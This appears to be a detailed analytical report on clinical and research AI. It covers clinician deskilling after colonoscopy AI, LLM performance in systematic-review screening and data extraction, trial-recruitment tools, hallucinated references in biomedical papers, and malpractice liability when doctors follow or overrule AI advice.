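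This argument fits some medical AI better than others. It closely fits software that clears the straightforward mammograms and passes the rest to radiologists. Radiologists would still get plenty of practice on difficult images, which might even sharpen their skills, but trainees would see few of the ordinary ones from which people learn what normal looks like. In colonoscopy, the doctor still steers the instrument and removes the polyps, so the only skill at risk is noticing them, and only if the doctor leaves that to the software.

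### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced Olympus's polyp-detection software in November and December 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so from then on the software was on only on randomly chosen days. It switched on and off automatically, and the doctors could not choose when to use it.

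The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done on days when the AI was off in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

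| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are too rare to draw firm conclusions from a study of this size.

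Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the image less when AI was on.

If they are right, the randomised trials of colonoscopy AI may have overstated its benefit, because doctors in those trials who also used AI would have done worse than usual at the unaided procedures. In the Polish data, comparing days with AI to days without it suggests that AI raises detection by three points, but detection with AI was three points lower than before the software arrived.

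### Could something else explain the drop?

The main result compares patients who came before the software arrived with patients who came after. The days with AI were chosen at random, but patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop.

One such change was the number of colonoscopies, which rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out this increase in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) and said that busier doctors may miss more. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from the waiting list. Those patients may have taken the places of people who would have come for screening, leaving the doctors no busier. But they may also have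 differed from the patients seen in the autumn, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that the suspension could have affected the result.

They reply that the known differences between the patients make the drop more striking. More of the later patients were men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), and men have more adenomas than women. However, the later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), which should lower detection. The statistical adjustment accounts for sex and age, but it only groups age into under 60 and 60 or over. It also can't fully account for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown for 37% of patients.

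The drop was very uneven. The later figures in this table come from the study's counts.

| Centre | Before AI | Afterwards, AI off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 points |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 points |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 points |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 points |

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. The researchers mention regression to the mean as a possible reason, since a centre that had an unusually good autumn will probably do less well in winter even if nothing else changes. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but not why the rate for all four together fell by six points, because nobody chose the centres for having had a good autumn. Five of the 19 endoscopists account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections, so the result may reflect a change in a few people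 more than in endoscopists generally.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the short period left less time for other influences, and that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much over a few months. But this also supports Osmani's point, because if the skills are that stable, the doctors probably still had them and were looking less carefully. Looking less carefully would be just as bad for patients as losing the skill, but much easier to reverse.

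A simple loss of unaided skill does not easily explain the results from days when AI was used. AI usually raises detection, but the rate on those days was 25.3%, below the earlier 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. Doctors may have searched less carefully on all days, with the software offsetting half of the resulting drop in detection. A change in patients or schedules that lowered detection on all days would produce the same figures.

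The journal later published several letters about the study. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may be shifting effort from spotting polyps to exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to remove. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI fails. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors did these other things better. The study team replied to the letters that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real. Sánchez similarly describes the finding as a signal from a single before-and-after study.

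### After the AI is gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for a lasting effect. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more than 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

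| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, interval 1.11 to 1.84). In the last phase, their adjusted odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). Before adjustment, they appeared to have kept part of the gain, but their patients in that phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, so there were more polyps to find. The experienced doctors showed no clear change.

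This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the odds ratio after the AI was removed (0.76 to 1.12) is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The doctors also went through the phases in a fixed order, so the result includes anything they learned or forgot over the years for other reasons.

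Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. Like the Polish doctors, they did some colonoscopies with AI and some without, but their unaided detection did not decline.

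The Japanese analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced kept improving without it, while the others showed no clear change. However, doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, and that improvement could hide some loss of skill due to AI.

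None of these studies randomised the doctors. A stronger trial would give AI to half of a group of endoscopists for several months, then switch it off and compare the two halves on similar patients. Detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% would take about 820 unaided colonoscopies per group by the formula used for the Penda trial, plus more to allow for clustering. A trial of that size would be quite feasible.

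### Learning with AI

The Norwegian results provide little evidence about never-skilling, because even the inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer in the last phase. The group's colonoscopies in that phase took place an average of 17 months after those in the first. Trainees would normally improve in that time, so the flat result could mean that the AI did no harm or that it slowed their learning.

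Clinicians could also learn from AI. In the 1970s work on abdominal pain, clinicians seemed to learn from the computer's feedback, but the gain faded when the feedback stopped. The Norwegian trainees also did better with help but showed no clear lasting benefit. Trainees may learn little from a box that appears around a polyp, because they never find out whether they would have seen the polyp alone. They would find out if the software waited until they had finished looking and then showed them what they had missed. Researchers would have to test the trainees with the software off to see whether they had learned anything.

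*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation, suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence, and monitoring their skills over time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* proposes that medical schools spend less time on memorising patterns and more on how diseases work, so that students can tell when an AI's diagnosis makes no physiological sense. The colonoscopy studies did not test either proposal.

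### What clinicians fear

Clinicians worry about deskilling far more than the evidence alone would justify. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* (2026) reports that 74% of US clinicians surveyed were concerned about it, including 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses. Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels between 11 and 14 March 2026. Healthcare Dive notes that Wolters Kluwer sells its own AI-backed decision support.

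The survey covered opinions and didn't test anyone's skills, so it isn't evidence that clinicians have lost any. It may not show much about who is at risk either, since people are often poor judges of their own decline. It does give a reason to study the problem soon, because nearly three-quarters of the doctors used AI for work at least weekly, up from 38% a year earlier. Many use it to summarise research or write notes, and the results from colonoscopy may not apply to those tasks.

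### Keeping unaided skill

The most common proposal for preventing skill loss is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the software off. Hospitals in Poland and Japan have in effect tried this, though not to test it as a safeguard. In Poland, 47% of the colonoscopies analysed after AI was introduced were done without it, yet unaided detection still fell. In Japan, doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not fall. So either a lot of unaided practice isn't always enough, or the Polish drop had another cause.

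Another drawback of practising without the AI on patients is that, if the AI works, those examined on a practice day don't benefit from it. Using recorded procedures would avoid this problem, but a doctor watching a video can't practise steering the instrument.

Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice would give them practice on every case without withholding the AI from anyone. Studies of how this affects the immediate decision have had mixed results, and the studies described here did not test whether it preserves skill over months or years. This approach suits a mammogram or a written diagnosis better than a colonoscopy, where the AI's box appears while the doctor is still looking. Clinicians might also put less effort into a first answer if they know the AI's advice will follow. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they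 expected AI support.

Testing clinicians without AI can't prevent a loss of skill, but it is the only way to detect one. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, which is roughly what the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese researchers did. Such an audit works much better for a department than for one doctor. If an endoscopist finds adenomas in 28 of 100 unaided colonoscopies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 37%, so a six-point drop would easily go unnoticed. Hospitals could instead test individual doctors every year on images or recordings with known answers, using different cases of similar difficulty each time. They should run the first test before introducing the AI, because without a baseline they can't tell whether a low score is new.

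## How well do people and AI work together in health research?

Clinicians rarely read every trial on a question. They follow guidelines based on systematic reviews, which collect and combine all the studies that meet rules set in advance. A review takes 67 weeks on average and costs more than $140,000, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*. Researchers therefore use LLMs for parts of the work. Because two people normally make each judgement in a review, the AI can replace one of them or check their work.

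### The steps of a review

1. **Search.** A researcher writes keyword queries for databases such as PubMed.
2. **Screening.** Two people independently read each title and abstract and discard the irrelevant ones, then do the same with the full text of the rest.
3. **Data extraction.** Two people copy each study's results into a table, or one copies and the other checks.
4. **Judging bias.** Reviewers rate how far flaws in each study could have distorted its result.
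5. **Synthesis.** The team combines the results, often in a meta-analysis, which is an average that gives more weight to more precise studies.

At the search step, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) used an LLM instead of a keyword filter to pick out randomised trials from PubMed records (*Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*). Asking a chatbot for papers is riskier. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence cited papers that don't exist. Claude still found 21 real, relevant papers that no other tool found, so a chatbot may usefully supplement a database search if someone checks each reference.

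### How well LLMs screen

Some of the best screening results are for otto-SR, which uses GPT-4.1 to screen studies and o3-mini to extract data, according to UBC Wiki. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a test on 32,357 records from five reviews. Otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant studies (its sensitivity) and discarded 97.9% of the irrelevant ones (its specificity). Graduate-level researchers kept 81.7% and discarded 98.1%.

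The company behind otto-SR published these figures, and the human score looks low. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomised trial in which one person screening abstracts missed about 13% of relevant studies and two people missed about 3%. So otto-SR may be no better than two careful human screeners.

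Other tests had more varied results. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 found at least 90% of the relevant studies in every review and cut the reading by 62% to 97%, but Qwen 2.5 found only 77% to 89%. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, the best model found every relevant study in a set of 800 records, while the best human found 77.5%. The researchers had chosen their prompts using the same 800 records, so the model's result is a best case.

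The choice of prompt greatly affects how well a large language model screens papers. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on open Llama and Mistral models and found that they identified 83.6% of relevant studies on average. The prompts that best balanced finding relevant studies with avoiding irrelevant ones would have saved more than eight weeks of work, but found only 72.2% of the relevant studies. The time saved does not justify missing that many studies in a review, because a person can discard irrelevant abstracts later but will never see relevant ones that the software has removed.

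### Losing three studies out of 100

Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant, and the tool has 97% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It keeps 97 relevant abstracts and loses 3. It also keeps 490 (10%) of the 4,900 irrelevant ones, so people have 587 abstracts to read instead of 5,000.

The number of relevant studies the review ultimately misses depends on what the people do. The table is based on three assumptions: one person misses 13% of relevant studies, a pair misses 3%, and human and AI errors are independent.

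| Arrangement | Relevant studies lost | Abstracts people read |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 13 | 5,000 |
| Two people | 3 | 5,000 each |
| AI first, then one person reads what it kept | 16 | 587 |
| AI first, then two people read what it kept | 6 | 587 each |
| One person and the AI, keeping whatever either keeps | 0.4 | 5,000, plus the disagreements |

The last arrangement is the safest. Even if the person also overlooked every study that the AI missed, the review would lose only three studies, the same number as with two people. Affengruber, Kleijnen and Gartlehner (2026) have published a plan to test AI in this role, *Detecting false exclusions in single-reviewer literature screening by using AI tools*. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) added GPT-5 to two human reviewers. This can't save screening time, but it might catch studies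 that both people miss.

The effect of losing three studies depends on how many remain and what the lost ones found. For example, ten trials of a blood-pressure drug might each have 100 patients who take the drug and a placebo in turn. If each trial has a standard error of 2 mmHg, the average of n trials has a standard error of 2/√n mmHg.

| Trials in the meta-analysis | Average reduction | 95% confidence interval |
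|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.5 mmHg | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| Seven, after losing three typical trials | 1.5 mmHg | 0.0 to 3.0 |
| Seven, after losing three that averaged 3.0 | 0.9 mmHg | −0.6 to 2.3 |

In the bottom row, the review can no longer conclude that the drug works. With 100 such trials, losing the same three would only lower the average from 1.50 to 1.45.

But a review with 100 relevant studies seldom combines all of them in one calculation. Only ten might report deaths, for example. If the tool lost three studies at random, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of them reported deaths, and a less than 0.1% chance that all three did. Software probably doesn't lose studies at random, however. If it misclassifies abstracts that use an unusual name for the treatment, it may lose several studies from the same country or decade.

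A conference abstract, *Artificial intelligence in systematic reviews*, examined 17 publications that an AI tool had wrongly excluded at the full-text stage. The researchers judged that 12 of them could have affected the review, because they covered a unique group of patients, reported an outcome or time point missing from the other studies, or contradicted those studies.

A much larger study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the trials that journals had since retracted. The result gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0% of them and changed direction in 8.4%. Meta-analyses with few studies changed most. Retracted trials may have unusually extreme results, so losing ordinary trials would probably change the results less.

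### Extracting data and judging bias

The best evidence on data extraction comes from a study within six reviews that were already under way. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) had Claude (versions 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) extract data and a person check it, while other people extracted data without AI. The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 studies.

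| | Claude, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or about 20 hours in a review of 30 studies. That is a good result for models that are now old, although Gartlehner and colleagues had trouble tracking time consistently. The most common error in both groups was an item the extractor had missed, which suggests that checkers should look for gaps as well as wrong entries.

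A 2026 randomised crossover trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found a smaller saving of 7.9 minutes, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 17.3). Accuracy was 100% with and without the LLM, but experts scored only 20 items in total. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that most evaluations in the wider literature used a single model, a small dataset or one run, and that several relied on LLMs to grade their own output.

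The otto-SR study compared the software's ratings of bias with the ratings people settled on after blinded checking. Agreement was 0.98 for randomised trials but 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests, where 1 is perfect agreement. LLMs seem weaker at writing up the results. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, they screened liver-disease papers with 82% to 93% sensitivity but produced poor manuscripts.

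### Finding patients for a trial

Researchers also have to screen patients for clinical trials. Staff read each patient's medical record and check it against a list of criteria, many of which can be checked only in free-text notes. RECTIFIER, built at the US hospital system Mass General Brigham, retrieves the relevant passages and uses an LLM to assess whether the patient meets each criterion.

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in February 2025, Ozan Unlu and colleagues tested a Mass General Brigham AI tool in recruiting patients for a heart failure study. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment* gives the counts.

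| | With RECTIFIER | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

Enrolment was 1.8 times as high with the tool, but the counts are small, and the rough 95% confidence interval is 1.05 to 3.2. About 7% of eligible patients enrolled in each group, so the gain came from finding more eligible patients. Speed may explain some of this, because eligibility decisions took much less time with the tool and staff working by hand may not have reviewed every record.

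POZ's *AI tool boosts clinical trials* explains that people checked the patients RECTIFIER selected before declaring them eligible. This protects patients from joining a trial that is unsafe for them, but eligible patients whom the tool rejects will be missed unless staff also check the rejections.

Even a very accurate tool can make mistakes on many patients when the list of criteria is long. In an earlier test, RECTIFIER was right 97.9% to 100% of the time on each of 13 criteria, and study staff were right 91.7% to 100% of the time, according to *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*. If a tool is right 98% of the time on each criterion and its errors are independent, it gets all 13 right for only 77% of patients (0.98¹³).

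Later evidence on another tool, TrialGPT, is encouraging but weaker because it isn't randomised. In *Translating evidence into practice*, an adapted version found nine of 11 eligible patients, while manual screening found four. The confidence interval for its sensitivity was 52% to 95%. A separate user study found that TrialGPT cut screening time by 42.6%, but *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* cautions that nobody has yet shown such gains in routine work at trial sites.

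### Invented references

LLMs still invent references when researchers ask for them. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* checked 300 references on neurocritical care generated by GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. Of these, 55.0% contained an inaccuracy, and 28.3% matched no existing publication.

Far fewer fabricated references reach print, but the number is rising quickly. In a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University reported finding 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

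The true number may be higher, because Topaz and colleagues kept only references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper may lack. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) used statistical analysis of 111 million references from papers and preprints to estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. However, AI writing tools may not have caused every fabricated reference in the *Lancet* audit, since the researchers couldn't rule out other causes.

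Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Topaz told CBS News that an AI app he was using to polish a paper had added a fake citation to it. The citation passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

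### Wrong numbers and unrepeated analyses

A wrong number in a table can do more damage than an invented reference and is harder to spot, since anyone can check a reference by looking for the paper. In the blood-pressure example, each trial's standard error of 2 comes from a standard deviation of 20 among 100 patients (20/√100). If an extractor enters the 2 as the standard deviation, the meta-analysis software calculates a standard error of 0.2. A trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so this trial gets 100 times the weight it should and accounts for 92% of the weighted average. People make this mistake too, and the AI's speed doesn't help if the checker only confirms that the number 2 appears in the paper, because that check would miss the error.

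Errors in an analysis are even harder to find, because someone has to redo the work. Xu and colleagues needed 60 trained volunteers just to extract the data for their recalculation. AI could greatly reduce the work involved in such checks. The otto-SR team used its software to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, with two people checking every discrepancy. The software found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the additional studies may have been published since. After the update, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

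That exercise worked as a check because people went back to the studies. An LLM that writes analysis code can produce a neat table from the wrong column of data, and a second LLM that is given only the table cannot detect the error. It would be safer for a second analyst to redo the analysis from the extracted data and check a sample of those data against the original papers.

### What Cochrane and its partners require

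In October 2025, Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, agreed a joint position on AI with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. According to Flemyng and colleagues, review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI, and a human must oversee its use.

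Authors must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, for example about which studies are eligible, how biased they are or how certain the evidence is. They generally don't have to report help with spelling or grammar. The report should cover:

- the tool's name and version, and the date of use
- its purpose and the steps of the review it affected
- the evidence that it works well enough for this review, and any checks of its output
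- its limitations and possible biases
- who funded the tool, and any interest the authors have in it

Authors should share prompts, outputs and code where practical. They should also plan in the protocol, before the review starts, how they will use AI. This makes it harder to try several tools and keep the one that gives the most convenient answer.

The statement asks developers to publish their tests and encourages authors to look for independent evaluations on similar topics. If authors are still unsure, they may need to pilot the tool on their own review. The statement sets no minimum sensitivity, so authors have to decide how many missed studies they can accept. A pilot may not help much with this, because a tool that finds all 20 relevant studies in a sample could still be missing up to about 15% of relevant studies, by the earlier rule of thumb (3/20).

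"Human oversight" also needs a more exact definition. In the example of 5,000 abstracts, a person who carefully reads all 587 that the tool kept cannot find the three it wrongly excluded. Cochrane's rapid reviews group is more specific in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, which tells authors not to fully automate any step of a review. This rule is cautious and could become hard to defend if independent tests confirm that software misses fewer studies than people do.

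Cochrane has begun a study that will compare AI tools with the usual pairs of human reviewers in about 15 review updates, according to Cochrane Caribbean's *Cochrane Launches Pioneering Study to Assess AI Tools in Evidence Synthesis*. The first two tools are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026.

### From a review to a patient

Errors in trials can spread through systematic reviews into guidelines. Xu and colleagues traced 1,330 retracted trials and found that later systematic reviews had included a quarter of them in their calculations. The retracted trials distorted the conclusions of 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents used evidence from these reviews. The study didn't measure harm to patients or look at AI errors. But a number that an LLM copied wrongly would spread in the same way, and would be harder to trace because no journal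 issues a notice about it.

Invented references are less likely to change a meta-analysis, because a paper that doesn't exist has no data to pool unless someone invents that too. They do more harm when a review or guideline cites them to support a claim about treatment. Topaz warns that doctors could base decisions on studies that never existed.

After the review is corrected, patients may still get the old advice until the guideline's authors notice the change and revise their recommendation. Even then, any clinical AI tool that retrieves the guideline will keep supplying the old version until someone replaces it.

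## Who answers for a mistake, and what does the law require?

Suppose a hospital's AI tool still recommends a treatment that the guideline no longer supports, a doctor prescribes it, and the patient comes to harm. The patient could sue the doctor, the hospital that supplied the tool or the company that made it. Courts have decided few such cases, so the best guides to the outcome are general law and experiments with mock jurors.

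### Negligence and product liability

A claim against a doctor is normally for negligence. In both the United States and Germany, according to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, the patient has to prove three things:

1. The doctor owed the patient a duty of care.
2. The doctor breached that duty.
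3. The breach caused the injury.

Whether the doctor was careful enough is often the hardest point to settle. The test is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances, and a court can't automatically decide that from whether the doctor followed or overruled the AI. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, the court appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the matter.

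A hospital usually answers for the negligence of staff it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for instance if it knows a tool is faulty and leaves it running.

Under strict product liability, the patient has to show that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Some product liability laws don't fully cover software. As Phillips (2026) explains in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, courts have held that software isn't a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which applies in England and Wales. The Act would cover AI built into a smart fridge, but generally not AI sold on its own. The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to include software.

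A contract may also protect the developer. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This is only one case, and Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do.

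### Two cases

**The AI is right and the doctor overrules it.** Software flags a brain bleed on a CT scan. The radiologist sees no bleeding and reports the scan as normal. There was a bleed, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

The radiologist clearly owed the patient a duty of care. The dispute will be over whether a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed after being warned to look for it. The patient must also show that prompt treatment would have prevented the damage. The developer has a good defence, because its software worked. The hospital will probably have to pay if it employs the radiologist, and it may also be at fault itself if it allowed only a few seconds per scan.

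**The AI is wrong and the doctor follows it.** A hospital's software recommends 4,500 mg of a chemotherapy drug every three weeks for a woman with ovarian cancer. The standard dose is 900 mg. The doctor accepts the recommendation, and the dose harms the patient.

In this case, the patient's expert will say that other doctors would have given 900 mg. "The computer recommended it" is a weak answer on its own, so the doctor needs to explain why this patient should have had five times the usual dose. The patient may also have a claim against the developer if the software was defective, but proving that could require the company's records and a technical expert. Although the hospital had made the tool part of routine care, the doctor is still the easiest target for a claim, because the record shows who ordered the drug.

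### How mock jurors judge the doctor

The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen, who devised the chemotherapy example in 2019, expected the law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read one of four versions of the example, in which the AI recommended the standard or the nonstandard dose and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new participants, including 248 German physicians who took the role of the court's expert.

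The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

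(The paper prints 60.07 for the 6.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, US adults judged doctors 1.22 points more favourably when the doctor's decision matched the AI's advice, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the standard dose improved ratings by only 0.68 points. Agreeing with the AI therefore affected ratings more than following ordinary practice did, and participants judged doctors who followed wrong advice more favourably than doctors who overruled right advice.

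Tacconelli and colleagues call their US result a replication, which is fair for the direction of the effect. But the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in 2020. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two recruitment companies may have supplied different kinds of participants.

In June 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed a lung cancer. Participants were asked for something closer to a verdict than ratings of reasonableness, which don't show who would win a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) draws on this research. The figures for the brain bleed come from that article and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities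 for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, with the share of its "no bleed" results that are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

Some of this penalty is reasonable, because a radiologist who had a warning and still missed the bleed had a better chance to find it. But jurors see only the warning that turned out to be true. In this report's first example, 98 of 116 alerts were false. A clinician who dismissed those 98 and two of the 18 true alerts would be right in 98% of the dismissals, but only the two mistakes could end in court. Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the physician when they were given error rates, which provide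 some of that missing background.

The order of work matters too. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a case involving a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI's flag already there, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. The patient's injury and the radiologist's conclusion were the same in both versions. Jurors may have valued the independent first reading or simply the extra effort, and the study can't separate the two.

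Participants in all these experiments answered online, without the expert witnesses and jury deliberation of a trial. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, as Tobia and colleagues note, though lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

### Pressure to defer and fear of following

A radiologist who doubts an AI flag can dismiss it or order another scan. The extra scan has little downside for the radiologist, while wrongly dismissing the flag could lead to a lost lawsuit. Baird says this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests. In this report's terms, the threat of a lawsuit probably raises the adoption rate and lowers the retention rate. Whether that helps or hurts patients depends on whether the AI is better than the doctor.

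All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that relying on AI uncritically could count as negligence. One was unsure how to document accepting or rejecting the AI's advice, since the note could later become evidence. *It's still 100% on me* (2026), which seems to draw on the same interviews, describes a physician who had testified in a malpractice case about a doctor who departed from guidelines after consulting a colleague. This physician thought that departing from guidelines on an AI's advice would carry the same risk.

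Doctors therefore usually protect themselves by following guidelines, but the juror experiments suggest that this protection is incomplete. In 2020, participants rated giving the standard dose against the AI's advice lower than giving the nonstandard dose with its support. Phillips reports that Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, fears clinicians will become a "liability sink", taking the blame for systems they can't control.

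In an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as harm from a bad weight-loss plan. About a third of them put some of the blame on the AI itself. When they learned that an AI can't legally bear fault, they often moved that share to the victim and the user. The cases weren't about doctors, but in a hospital the user would usually be the clinician, who might take on some of the AI's share of the blame in the same way.

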